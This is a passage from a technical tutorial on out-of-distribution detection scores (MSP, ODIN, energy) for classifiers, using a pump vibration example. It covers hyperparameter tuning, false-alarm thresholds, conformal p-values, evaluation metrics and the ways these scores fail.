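| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 4.3% | 95.3% | 99.1% |
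| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, shrunk | 40.8% | 7.5% | 94.1% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 67.8% | 26.9% | 83.0% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, shrunk | 82.2% | 57.0% | 70.4% | 85.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 100.0% | 100.0% | 30.6% | 40.5% |

The improvement in the first row is the best-known result for ODIN. In the last row, the detector accepted every noise image and usually ranked noise as more familiar than real photographs. A broken cable could send similar noise to the pump's classifier. This failure depends on the network, though, since the CIFAR-10 network with ODIN accepted none of the noise images.

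Cropped photographs were easier to detect than shrunk ones. Liang and colleagues measured the statistical distance between each OOD set and CIFAR-100. It was 0.41 for the cropped TinyImageNet images and 0.09 for the shrunk ones. In their tests, detection generally became harder as the OOD images became more similar to the known ones.

ODIN did less well in the later comparisons described in the previous section.

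### Choosing the temperature and the step size

Training does not set T or ε, so they have to be chosen separately. In a later version of their experiments, Liang and colleagues tuned them once on iSUN, a separate set of 8,925 natural scenes, rather than for each OOD test set. They tried ten temperatures from 1 to 1,000 and 21 step sizes from 0 to 0.004, and kept the pair with the lowest FPR95. This gave T = 1000 in every case, with ε = 0.0014 for the CIFAR-10 DenseNet and 0.002 for the CIFAR-100 DenseNet.

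The settings transferred well between most of the image sets. The CIFAR-10 network accepted 7.5% of the shrunk TinyImageNet images as in-distribution when the settings were tuned on any of five other OOD sets, two of them pure noise, but 14.9% when they were tuned on cropped LSUN scenes. *ODIN*, the code released with the method, lists zero as the best step size for those scenes on this network, which probably explains the higher rate. The best step size ranges from 0 to 0.0048 across the four networks listed, and the code's documentation says that the right value depends on the model.

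Different settings have worked best with other data and networks. *Image-based OoD-Detector Principles on Graph-based Input Data in Human Action Recognition* (2020) used recordings of moving human skeletons, which are closer to sensor data than photographs are. When the OOD data were unseen actions from the same dataset, FPR95 was lowest at T = 1.6, and above T = 100 no threshold was certain to accept 95% of ID inputs. One possible cause is rounding, because high temperatures bring the scores closer together. In *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O* (2022), a test on hard photographs, one network achieved the highest AUROC with T = 100 and ε = 0.0024, while another achieved the lowest FPR95 with T = 1000 and no perturbation.

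Many users don't tune T and ε. *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (Sergin, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used T = 1000 and ε = 0.0012, taken from the original ODIN work, to look for new kinds of defect in images of hot-rolled steel. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) used ε = 0.002 for both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

ODIN can beat MSP even without OOD data for tuning. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) compared the two on 16 pairs of image datasets with standard settings, and ODIN had the higher AUROC on 14. Tuning on OOD samples did not change that count. With classifiers trained on only a tenth of the data, tuning raised it from 13 to 16. These counts do not measure the size of the differences.

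Software adds another source of variation, because programs that offer "ODIN" do not all compute the same score:

- The MATLAB detector in the MathWorks example lists a temperature and a threshold but no step size, so it appears to apply only the temperature.
- pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.odin*, part of a library of detectors, has a default ε of 0.05, about 25 times the value for the CIFAR-100 DenseNet. Its default step raises only the top logit, and its final softmax uses no temperature. Changing T therefore has no effect on the score unless the user supplies a different loss function.
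- *VMF-GOS* (2026) keeps the perturbation but computes an energy score from the altered input.

### Generalized ODIN

In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) tried to remove the need for OOD tuning data. They fixed T at 1000 and tested six values of ε between 0.0025 and 0.08, choosing the one that gave the highest average score on held-out ID data. They argue that if a step raises ID scores a lot, that should be enough to separate them from OOD scores. But the procedure never measures how much the same step raises OOD scores. To first order, a larger step always raises the score, so the procedure selects roughly the largest step for which that approximation still holds on ID data.

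The table gives FPR95 for DenseNets. The tuned ODIN figures come from earlier experiments on the same network design, so differences in training may explain part of the gap.

| Known data | OOD data | MSP | ODIN, ε chosen on ID data | ODIN, tuned on OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, shrunk | 52.6% | 48.1% | 7.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, shrunk | 43.7% | 40.8% | 3.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 59.5% | 51.3% | 13.8% |
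| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, shrunk | 77.7% | 40.6% | 57.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN, shrunk | 76.3% | 36.0% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 81.1% | 64.7% | 29.4% |

Without OOD data for tuning, ODIN lost most of its advantage over MSP on CIFAR-10, and its AUROC was lower than MSP's on five of the eight OOD sets tested. On CIFAR-100 it kept a clear advantage over MSP, and on two OOD sets it did better than the tuned version.

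The second proposal by Hsu and colleagues changes the classifier, so it requires retraining and is not a post-hoc score. Each logit becomes a ratio h_i(x)/g(x), where h_i measures how well the input matches class i and g acts as a temperature that the network learns to set for each input. The detector uses the largest h_i as its score. In the six comparisons above, the best-performing variant reduced FPR95 to between 2% and 23%, while accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 77.0% to 75.9%.

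Hsu and colleagues also tested semantic and covariate shift separately, which matters more for the pump. They trained a classifier on photographs of 173 kinds of object. On photographs of other objects, a purely semantic shift, ODIN with ε chosen on ID data had an AUROC of 69.9%, worse than MSP's 75.1%. ODIN did better than MSP on sketches of the known objects (80.7% against 75.5%) and on quick doodles of them (96.4% against 78.8%). If the pattern carries over, ODIN would be better than MSP at detecting a replaced accelerometer and worse at detecting a new fault recorded by the old one. MSP would then be the better choice for a maintenance crew that mainly wants to catch new faults.

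### Adapting the step to sensor channels

The three colour channels of an image share one unit and a similar range. The code for ODIN divides the step in each channel by that channel's standard deviation. Since the network receives standardised pixels, this makes the step the same size in every channel when measured in original brightness. A step of 0.0014 is then about a third of one level on the 0 to 255 scale.

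This convention makes little sense for sensors with different units. Suppose the pump's classifier also received the motor's temperature and current, with all inputs standardised and ε = 0.002.

| Channel | Standard deviation in training | Step with the division | Step without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration | 0.2 g | 0.002 g (1% of the deviation) | 0.0004 g (0.2%) |
| Temperature | 8 °C | 0.002 °C (0.025%) | 0.016 °C (0.2%) |
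| Current | 0.5 A | 0.002 A (0.4%) | 0.001 A (0.2%) |

With the division, the step in vibration is 40 times as large as the step in temperature, relative to how much each channel normally varies. This ratio comes only from the choice of units and would change if someone recorded the temperature in Fahrenheit. Standardising each channel and leaving out the division is more sensible. The division is optional in pytorch-ood.

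Even in standardised units, every reading with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount, however noisy its channel is, because the sign function discards the gradient's size. If the vibration readings have random noise of 0.04 g, a step of 0.0004 g is 1% of the noise. But if the slower temperature sensor has noise of only 0.01 °C, its step of 0.016 °C is larger than the noise, and the altered signal may jump up and down between neighbouring readings in a way that no real motor could produce. The score then depends on how the classifier responds to that artificial signal.

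An engineer could instead give each channel c its own step ε_c, for example one proportional to the channel's measured noise. The first-order rise in the log score is then the sum of ε_c · ‖∇_c log S‖₁ over the channels, where ∇_c is the gradient with respect to channel c. This goes beyond the original method, so it would need its own test.

The window length matters too, because the L1 norm adds up the gradients of all the readings. Gungor and colleagues tested ODIN and other detectors on time-series datasets whose inputs range from 16 numbers (2 channels with 8 readings each) to 138,672 (963 channels with 144 each). A step size that works for one of these datasets can easily be wrong for another. Even on the pump, changing from one-second to ten-second windows would be a reason to choose ε again.

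The hardest problem is finding data to tune on. Liang and colleagues could use iSUN because other collections of photographs already existed, but nobody has recordings of future bearing wear or of sensors a plant has not yet bought. Simulated changes are a partial substitute. The MathWorks example creates its OOD images by multiplying the originals by 0.3 and adding 0.1, which for an accelerometer would correspond to a loss of sensitivity and a constant offset. Settings tuned this way may not suit the real change. The best ε also depends on the network, so retraining the classifier means choosing ε again.

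Setting ε = 0 is a cautious starting point. It needs no gradient, and the score then depends only on the average gap between logits. The perturbation is worth the extra computation only if it improves detection for several different simulated changes and for recordings of any real fault left out of training.

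## Setting the threshold and estimating false alarms

MSP, ODIN and the energy score all need a threshold before they can be used to flag inputs. The usual procedure for setting one needs only ID data. An engineer scores windows held out from training, sorts the scores, and sets the threshold so that 95% of the windows pass. With 2,000 held-out pump windows and the negative energy as the score, the threshold goes just above the 100th lowest value. The 95% figure is a research convention, as Hassan notes, and there is no pump-specific reason to use it.

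The windows used to set the threshold must be new to the classifier. Training lowers the energy of most windows it uses, so these tend to score as more in-distribution than new windows from the same healthy motor. A threshold based on them would be too high, and more than 5% of new ID windows would fall below it.

### Which data to hold out

Holding out a random sample of all recorded windows has nearly the same problem. Two windows from the same pump, a few seconds apart, are nearly identical. If one goes into training and the other into the held-out set, the held-out window's score is a poor guide to how a new recording will score. The threshold then looks fine in testing but produces too many false alarms in use.

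*DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues, 2025) describes two standard alternatives to random splitting. Group cross-validation keeps related observations on the same side of the split, and time-series cross-validation keeps the data in time order. The paper's own framework groups the OOD classes but splits the ID data at random, which suits a collection of separate photographs better than a stream of sensor readings.

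For the pump, the split should match how the detector will be used. If the classifier will run on new pumps, the engineer should hold out whole pumps. If it will stay on the same pumps, it is better to hold out the latest days. The engineer should also set aside other pumps or days and use them only to check the finished detector's false-alarm rate.

A false-alarm estimate based on many windows can still be unreliable if the windows come from only a few machines. Suppose four held-out pumps contribute equally, and the threshold flags 1%, 2%, 3% and 14% of their windows. The average is 5%, but the fourth pump's crew gets almost three times as many false alarms as expected, and a fifth pump could be worse still. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (Graf, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of variation in images of mouse liver,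 where the false-alarm rate differed between validation and test data because the healthy tissue samples varied in how much glycogen they stored.

The true false-alarm rate can also miss its target by chance, even when the held-out windows are independent draws from the same distribution as future ID windows. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives the exact distribution of the true rate in that case. For a 5% target, its standard deviation is about 2.2 percentage points with 100 held-out windows, 0.7 with 1,000 and 0.2 with 10,000. The relative error depends on the number of held-out windows times the target rate, so a 1% target needs about five times as many windows as a 5% target for the same relative precision. Consecutive pump windows resemble each other, so the 86,400 windows in a day of recording give much less precision than 86,400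 independent windows would.

### From a percentage to a workload

At one window a second, the pump produces 86,400 windows a day. If all of them are ID, a 5% false-alarm rate means 4,320 false alarms, or one every 20 seconds on average. False alarms often come in runs, for example whenever a heavy truck passes, so there will be fewer separate interruptions. The engineer can count these interruptions on the held-out days.

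Most alarms will also be false if OOD windows are rare. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 windows are OOD and that the detector has an FPR95 of 33%, the energy score's average with CIFAR-10 in the 2020 comparison. The detector catches 67 of the 100 OOD windows and flags 495 of the 9,900 ID ones, so only 67 of its 562 alarms, about 12%, are correct. A better score would not help much at this threshold, because even if the detector caught all 100 OOD windows, only 17% of its alarms would be correct.

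In general, if a share π of the windows is OOD, and the detector flags a share d of the OOD windows and a share a of the ID windows, then

share of alarms that are right = πd / [πd + (1 − π)a]

With equal numbers of ID and OOD windows, 93% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025) criticise an earlier benchmark's use of equal numbers as unrealistic. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) reports average precision, a metric based on the share of correct alarms, separately for each proportion of OOD data.

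A stricter threshold flags only windows that look more unusual, so it raises fewer false alarms but misses more OOD windows. The table shows this trade-off for the same 10,000 windows. Its figures hold if ID and OOD scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, with means far enough apart that a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate detects 67% of OOD windows.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day if all windows are ID | OOD windows caught, of 100 | ID windows flagged, of 9,900 | Share of alarms that are right |
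|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17,280 | 89 | 1,980 | 4% |
| 5% | 4,320 | 67 | 495 | 12% |
| 1% | 864 | 40 | 99 | 29% |
| 0.1% | 86 | 16 | 10 | 61% |

Lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% avoids 396 false alarms but misses 27 more OOD windows. That is worthwhile unless missing one OOD window is worse than raising about 15 false alarms. Missed windows matter less when a fault lasts. A loose mounting affects thousands of windows a day, so a detector that catches 40% of them may still raise an alarm within seconds. But the misses may not be spread evenly across faults, and the detector could miss nearly every window of a fault that closely resembles a known class.

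Real scores need not follow the normal model. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, measured the trade-off for ODIN on a CIFAR-10 network. At a 5% false-alarm rate, ODIN missed 51% of the house-number images in SVHN, and at 20% it missed 17%. For TinyImageNet photographs, the same two thresholds missed 4.3% and 0.5%, so accepting more false alarms gained very little. An engineer who must set the threshold before seeing the OOD data can't know which case will apply.

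### Other threshold rules

One way to set the threshold is to maximize Youden's J, the share of OOD inputs flagged minus the share of ID inputs flagged. This requires examples of OOD data and gives the two shares equal weight, however rare OOD inputs are. In the model behind the table, J is largest at a false-alarm rate of about 15%. At that threshold, the detector would catch 85 of the 100 OOD windows but also flag 1,471 ID windows, and a pump running normally would produce almost 13,000 false alarms a day.

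Hahn, Voets and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction*, set a threshold without OOD examples. They predicted the quality of welds from current and voltage readings, with the training and validation data kept in time order. They used J to choose the threshold that best separated correct from wrong predictions on the validation data, presuming that the wrong ones were potentially OOD. But the validation welds all had the same type of joint as the training welds, and the best classifier was only 65% accurate, so many of the errors probably came from the difficulty of the task rather than from unfamiliar data.

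A threshold chosen this way is meant to catch wrong labels, which may be what a maintenance crew cares about, but it isn't a threshold for OOD inputs. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict material properties, shows how much the two goals can differ. On average, its detectors separated ID from OOD materials hardly better than chance. Yet for every detector reported, rejecting the most suspicious inputs lowered the prediction error more than random rejection did in the median setting.

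To catch both OOD inputs and likely errors, an engineer can set two thresholds, for example one on the energy score and one on MSP, and accept only windows that pass both. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* tested such pairs on the OpenOOD image benchmark. Using an OOD score alongside MSP helped on far-OOD images but made little difference on near-OOD ones. A second threshold can also raise the false alarm rate. If each threshold accepts 95% of ID windows, the pair flags between 5% and 10% of them.

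#### One threshold per class

A single threshold can reject too many windows from rare classes. If bearing faults make up 2.5% of the held-out windows, a threshold that accepts 95% of all windows could reject every bearing fault. A separate threshold for each predicted class prevents this by accepting 95% of the windows that the classifier assigns to that class. However, a lower threshold for "worn bearing" also accepts more unfamiliar faults that the classifier mistakes for worn bearings. This threshold would also be based on little data, since 2.5% of 2,000 windows is 50, and the two or three with the lowest scores would determine it.

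Graf and colleagues compared the two approaches on liver tissue, using healthy tissue and several common abnormalities as the known classes. Their main score was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's internal features lie from the centre of a class.

| Score | Known abnormalities flagged as OOD: one threshold / per class | Unknown abnormalities not flagged as OOD: one threshold / per class |
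|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 28.1% / 3.6% | 1.0% / 10.6% |
| MSP | 1.5% / 2.0% | 69.7% / 67.5% |
| Energy | 2.1% / 2.7% | 46.0% / 40.2% |

The change for the Mahalanobis distance is large partly because the thresholds also accepted different shares of the known data, 98.6% for the single threshold and 99.6% for the class thresholds. For MSP and energy, both types of threshold accepted 99.8%, and the effect was small and in the opposite direction. Class thresholds are therefore most useful when the held-out scores differ clearly between classes, which an engineer can check with one histogram per class.

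### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value replaces the raw score with a rank. The engineer sets aside n ID windows for calibration and computes, for a new window x with score s(x),

p(x) = [1 + number of calibration windows with a score of s(x) or lower] / (n + 1)

where a higher score means more ID-like. Suppose there are 999 calibration windows, and 19 of them have a negative energy as low as the new window's or lower. The p-value is then 20/1,000, or 0.02, and a detector with a 5% limit flags the window.

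This is almost the same rule as the usual 95% threshold, but it also guarantees that an ID window has at most a 5% chance of being flagged, whichever score is used and however few calibration windows there are. If the new window comes from the same source as the other 999, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so its chance of landing in the lowest 50 is 5%.

The argument depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration windows and the new window is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. *ConfHit* (2026) also requires the data used to train the score to be separate from the calibration data. Held-out windows from last month and a new window from a slightly more worn pump are not exchangeable, so as the data drift, the threshold becomes outdated and the guarantee no longer holds.

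Even under exchangeability, the 5% false alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. Bates and colleagues point out that an engineer with an unlucky set can get too many false alarms for as long as the detector runs. With 100 calibration windows and a 10% limit, there is a real chance that the true rate exceeds 15%. Bates and colleagues offer corrections that limit the false alarm rate for the engineer's own calibration set, with a confidence chosen in advance. With 1,000 calibration windows and 90% confidence, one correction raises a p-value from 0.025 to 0.038, so the detector flags fewer windows, including fewer OOD ones.

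In the rarity example, 88% of the flagged windows were ID although the false-alarm rate was exactly 5%. A p-value of 0.02 therefore does not mean that the window has a 2% chance of being ID. To limit the share of alarms that are wrong, Bates and colleagues apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to a batch of m windows. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k · q / m, and flags the k windows with the smallest p-values. They prove that the share of wrong alarms is then at most q on average over calibration sets, provided that the ID windows are independent. Consecutive pump windows are not independent, so the proof does not cover them.

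The procedure also needs a lot of calibration data. If a batch has 10,000 windows and wrong alarms are limited to 10% of all alarms, 999 calibration windows give a smallest possible p-value of 0.001, so the procedure flags either at least 100 windows or none. With 99,999 calibration windows, it could flag just one.

### Why AUROC does not settle the choice

AUROC averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%, and most of that range is useless to a maintenance crew. Because rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of the range, a detector could catch nothing until its false-alarm rate reached 1% and still have an AUROC of 99%.

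*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests detectors on sequential data from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting in an environment. It measures the delay before detection, AUROC, and the false-alarm rate at a threshold that catches 95% of anomalies. For simple anomalies, the same few detectors did best on all three measures. For changes in how the environment behaves, the best detectors often differed between measures, so a user has to decide which measure matters most.

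Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object that benchmarks often set the threshold separately for each OOD dataset, which nobody can do in practice. They recommend choosing one threshold from ID data, or from a separate OOD set, and keeping it for every test. FPR95 as defined for the pump fits this recommendation because its threshold depends only on ID data. The reversed version fixes the share of OOD inputs caught, so its threshold can change with each OOD dataset.

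They also propose a new metric, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). It takes scores between 0 and 1, with higher values for more OOD-like inputs, and plots the false-alarm rate and the missed-detection rate against the threshold. AUTC is the average of the areas under the two curves, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The first area equals the mean score of the ID inputs, and the second equals one minus the mean score of the OOD inputs. Hence

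AUTC = ½ · [1 − (mean OOD score − mean ID score)]

AUTC improves as the gap between the two means widens, because a small error in the threshold should then do less harm. But it can give the better score to a detector that works less well at the threshold in use. On TinyImageNet, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared ODIN with SNGP, a network trained to be less certain far from its training data. SNGP had the better (lower) AUTC, 26% against 34%, but at a 5% false-alarm rate it missed 14% of the OOD images, while ODIN missed 4%.

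AUTC also depends on the scale of the scores. Squaring every score changes the AUTC, even though squaring the threshold as well would leave every decision the same. The energy score has no fixed range, so users must first map it to the interval from 0 to 1, and the AUTC depends on the mapping they choose. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, who introduced AUTC, acknowledge that it depends on scale and advise reporting the error rates at a fixed threshold alongside it.

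In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) correct AUROC for the limited size of the test set, so that, with 99% confidence, the false-alarm rates behind it are not underestimated. For a CIFAR-10 network tested on near-OOD images, the correction lowered AUROC for MSP, energy and ODIN by 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points. That is larger than the gap between MSP and energy, which is a reason not to choose between them based on that gap. The corrected AUROC still averages over all thresholds.

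*From Misclassifications to Outliers* proposes DS-F1 for detectors with two thresholds. Precision is the share of accepted inputs that are ID and correctly classified, and recall is the share of all ID inputs that the system accepts and classifies correctly. DS-F1 is the highest harmonic mean of precision and recall over all pairs of thresholds. It describes a decision rule more directly than AUROC does, but its thresholds are the ones that score best on the test data. An engineer would have to choose the thresholds on one set of pumps or days and measure the result on another, and precision would still depend on how common OOD inputs are in the test.

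## Where the scores fail even without drift

A threshold helps only if the score ranks most OOD inputs below most ID ones. All three scores can rank some OOD inputs above ID ones, even if the machine and its sensors have not changed since training.

### High confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that many neural networks become almost certain of some label if an input is large enough. The theorem covers networks whose units apply the ReLU function, max(0, t), in the usual fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, with or without pooling. The proof has three steps:

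1. Each ReLU unit either passes its value on or outputs zero. As long as no unit switches between the two, the logits are an affine function of the input, f(x) = Vx + a. The on-off patterns divide the input space into a finite number of regions, each with its own V and a.
2. Multiplying an input x by a growing factor α moves it along a ray away from the origin. Every region is convex, so a ray that leaves a region cannot enter it again. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually stays in one of them.
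3. In that last region, the logit of class k is α · s_k + a_k, where the slope s_k is row k of V multiplied by x. The class with the largest slope pulls ahead of the others at a constant rate, so its softmax probability tends to one.

The theorem assumes that no two rows of V are identical in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. The theorem holds for almost every x, except in directions where two classes tie for the largest slope. If the software standardises its inputs, the origin is the average training input, and scaling an input by α multiplies its deviation from that average by α.

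In an invented example, the three logits along a pump window's ray have slopes of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.7 in the last region, with constants of 1, 3 and −4. The last column gives the average gap between the top logit and the others, which determines the ODIN score at a high temperature if ODIN does not alter the input.

| Scale α | Logits (normal, worn bearing, imbalance) | MSP | Negative energy | Average gap |
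|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5, 4, −7.5 | 0.622 | 4.47 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 6, 5, −11 | 0.731 | 6.31 | 9.0 |
| 20 | 11, 7, −18 | 0.982 | 11.02 | 16.5 |
| 40 | 21, 11, −32 | 0.99995 | 21.00 | 31.5 |

All three scores rate the window as more familiar the further it moves from the training data. For the energy score, the limit follows from the same formula:

−E(αx) = α · s_max + a_max + a term that vanishes as α grows

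where s_max is the largest slope and a_max is the constant of that class. If s_max is negative, the negative energy falls without limit and the detector correctly flags the input. If s_max is positive, the negative energy rises without limit. Ordinary training favours the second case. It tends to keep the mean logit nearly constant, so the slopes add up to about zero, and the largest of several unequal numbers that add up to zero is positive.

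Energy can therefore rank a greatly magnified window above every normal one, while MSP can at most tie it with the most confident normal windows. But because negative energy has no upper limit, an engineer can add a second threshold to flag windows whose negative energy is far higher than anything in the held-out data.

Hein and colleagues point out that a high temperature does not help, and ODIN's perturbation moves the input further toward higher confidence. At T = 1000, the score approaches one only when the input is scaled up enormously. But the threshold is just above one divided by the number of classes, so a modest increase in the average gap between the largest logit and the others is enough to pass it.

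The theorem applies only to unbounded inputs, and pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues therefore also scaled up random noise images until the classifier's confidence reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the valid range, but after projection back into it, at least 98.7% of them still got a confidence above 95%.

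An accelerometer's range is limited too, but the limits may be far from its usual readings. If a sensor can measure up to 16 g and the motor's vibration has a standard deviation of 0.2 g, a hard knock could produce readings 80 standard deviations from the average. Upward drift in the sensor's gain scales up each window of readings, which moves the windows along such rays more slowly than a knock does.

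Someone who controls the inputs can also raise a classifier's confidence on purpose, so none of these scores protects against deliberate evasion.

### Why deep networks often do better

In published tests on images, softmax confidence achieves AUROCs of 75% to 99%, according to Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*. MSP would be useless for detection if confidence rose in every direction away from the training data. They attribute the results to two properties of trained networks.

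The scores depend partly on how the classes are arranged in the last layer. Each class has a weight vector there, and training tends to spread these vectors evenly, which leaves a large region of low confidence between them. Pearce and colleagues trained a small network on three handwritten digits while holding the last layer fixed in various arrangements. Accuracy was at least 99.2% with every arrangement, but the AUROC against pictures of clothing was 98.9% for the even arrangement and only 70% to 74% for three uneven ones. Accuracy on known classes therefore did not indicate how well the classifier would detect unknown ones.

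The other property is that deep networks filter their inputs. Their later layers respond to features that distinguish the known classes, and an unfamiliar input usually contains fewer of these, or contains them in odd combinations. Without a bias term, the logit of class k is

z_k = ‖w_k‖ · ‖h‖ · cos θ_k

where h is the vector of last-layer features, w_k is the weight vector of the class and θ_k is the angle between them. Weak features make h short, which has the same effect on the softmax as a high temperature and lowers the MSP. To test this, Pearce and colleagues fed about 100 million random black-and-white patterns to a digit classifier. The patterns with the highest confidence were noisy, but all had features reminiscent of digits.

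This reply does not contradict the theorem, because the two works mean different things by "far". Magnifying an input strengthens its distinguishing features, so filtering does not lower the network's confidence. Pearce and colleagues argue that magnification is mainly a problem in low-dimensional examples, and not an obvious one for images, text or sound, whose values have limits. At the pump, however, a knock or a severe fault can magnify the signal. A classifier that receives only a few summary numbers per window, such as the overall vibration level and the highest peak, also resembles their low-dimensional examples, in which a network has little to filter.

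They also estimated why detection falls short of an AUROC of 100%. For a ResNet-18 trained on each of five image datasets in turn, high confidence on inputs far from the data and ambiguity between known classes together lowered the AUROC by 4.2 percentage points on average. Overlap, where known and unknown inputs produce the same last-layer features, lowered it by another 7.4 points. The overlap figure is probably too high, because it includes any errors in the density model used to estimate it.

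Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned had almost no such losses, and their MSP had an average AUROC of 99.0%. But these tests were easy, because the network had to distinguish satellite images, cancer images, pets, flowers and bean leaves from one another.

Pretraining did not help in a more recent test. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 to recognise five apple leaf conditions, including healthy. The model reached a balanced accuracy (the average over the classes) of 93.4%.

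| OOD images | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, energy | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 41.5% | 40.4% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Cars | 48.2% | 51.6% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Textures | 77.5% | 77.7% | 94.2% | 95.6% |

Both scores usually ranked a flower as more familiar than a real apple leaf. This might be because flowers resemble leaves, but that would not explain the results for cars. A network that only has to separate five leaf conditions may need few features, and a pump classifier with three classes is closer to this case than to ImageNet. Fine-tuning the classifier with an energy-based loss and 1,600 unrelated images raised the AUROC for flowers to 95.2% but lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. A score that depends on this fine-tuning is no longer post-hoc.

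### Ambiguity mistaken for novelty

MSP is low when the softmax splits probability among known labels and high when one label gets most of it. In the earlier pump examples, the ID window with early bearing wear had an MSP of 0.62, while an OOD window with a loose mounting that resembles imbalance could have one near 1. No MSP threshold can accept the first window and flag the second.

Li and colleagues, who argue that OOD detectors measure the wrong thing, tested both kinds of error on classifiers trained on ImageNet. To test ambiguity, they used ID photographs that human annotators had given several valid labels. The logit-based scores separated these from photographs of new objects with an AUROC of only about 60%. For the opposite error, they used pictures of striped textures, which are not an ImageNet class. The classifiers were as confident about the stripes as about known objects, and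 detection was close to chance.

In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish cars from trucks and then gave it photographs of dogs. It labeled many of them "truck", with about the same confidence as for real trucks. Learning what separates dogs from trucks didn't help the network tell cars from trucks, so its training didn't push it to learn that.

Such errors were common in their broader tests. Across 14 ImageNet models and three OOD datasets, MSP accepted 66.5% of the OOD images on average at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. The other logit-based scores, including energy, accepted more than 60%. Larger models did better, but a version of DINOv2 with internet-scale pretraining still accepted 45% to 56% with MSP, depending on the dataset. These figures do not predict the error rate of a classifier of three pump conditions, because it has fewer pairs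 of classes to confuse than one with 1,000 classes.

Li and colleagues also examined several common remedies:

- Ensembles and Bayesian methods measure how much plausible versions of a model disagree. With more training data the versions agree more, even on unfamiliar inputs, so detection can get worse.
- Outlier exposure trains the classifier to be uncertain about a set of unrelated examples. This improved the detection of most new classes, but it reduced accuracy on covariate-shifted images of known classes by more than 10%.
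- An extra "unknown" class worked only for inputs similar to its training examples. With cups and skyscrapers as the examples, a classifier of keyboards and porcupines recognised bottles and cans as unknown but not hamsters and mice.

They still consider an extra class the most natural solution if its examples represent the inputs the classifier will receive. For the pump, those examples might be recordings of several real faults outside the three labels, but the next new fault may not resemble them.

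### The case for predicting errors

One defence of MSP is that users mainly need to know when a label is wrong, whatever the reason. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) calls this goal failure detection and distinguishes it from new-class detection. A low MSP for early bearing wear counts as a success under this goal, because the classifier may well choose the wrong label when two are plausible.

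Jaeger and colleagues found that no method they tested outperformed the MSP baseline at detecting classifier failures across a realistic range of causes. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) reports that none of the more advanced scores it compared did consistently better than softmax confidence across datasets. It also found that methods with better OOD detection were not necessarily better at finding errors on ordinary inputs.

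The experiments in *ImageNet-OOD* suggest that this is because newer detectors improved on earlier benchmarks mainly by giving more ID-like scores to misclassified ID images, and only slightly by detecting more OOD images. This raises the AUROC for OOD detection but makes the score less useful for finding classification errors. For example, inputs like pump window C, whose two high logits nearly tie, get ID-like energy scores.

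The defence addresses only half of the critique. Labeling a dog "truck" is also an error, and MSP misses it under either goal, so changing the goal does not help with a new fault that looks like a known one. How the alarms are used also matters. If the crew checks the motor by hand after an alarm, ambiguous windows are worth flagging. But if an engineer collects flagged windows to find new faults for the next version of the classifier, most of them may be early bearing wear.

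### Changes that never reach the logits

Two inputs with the same logits have the same MSP and the same energy, however different the inputs are. For example, if the software rescales each window to the same average and spread before passing it to the network, every magnified copy of a window becomes the same input. This rescaling prevents the overconfidence described by Hein and colleagues, but it also hides any change in the overall vibration level.

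Information can also disappear in the last layer, as Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues (2024), in *FEVER-OOD*, show for the energy score. Suppose the network computes d features h(x) and turns them into K logits with a weight matrix W:

f(x) = Wᵀh(x)

Suppose an OOD input v has features h(v) = h(x) + δ, where x is an ID input. Its logits are then f(x) + Wᵀδ, which equal the logits of x whenever Wᵀδ = 0. The vectors δ that satisfy this condition form the null space of Wᵀ, which has at least d − K dimensions when there are more features (d) than classes (K).

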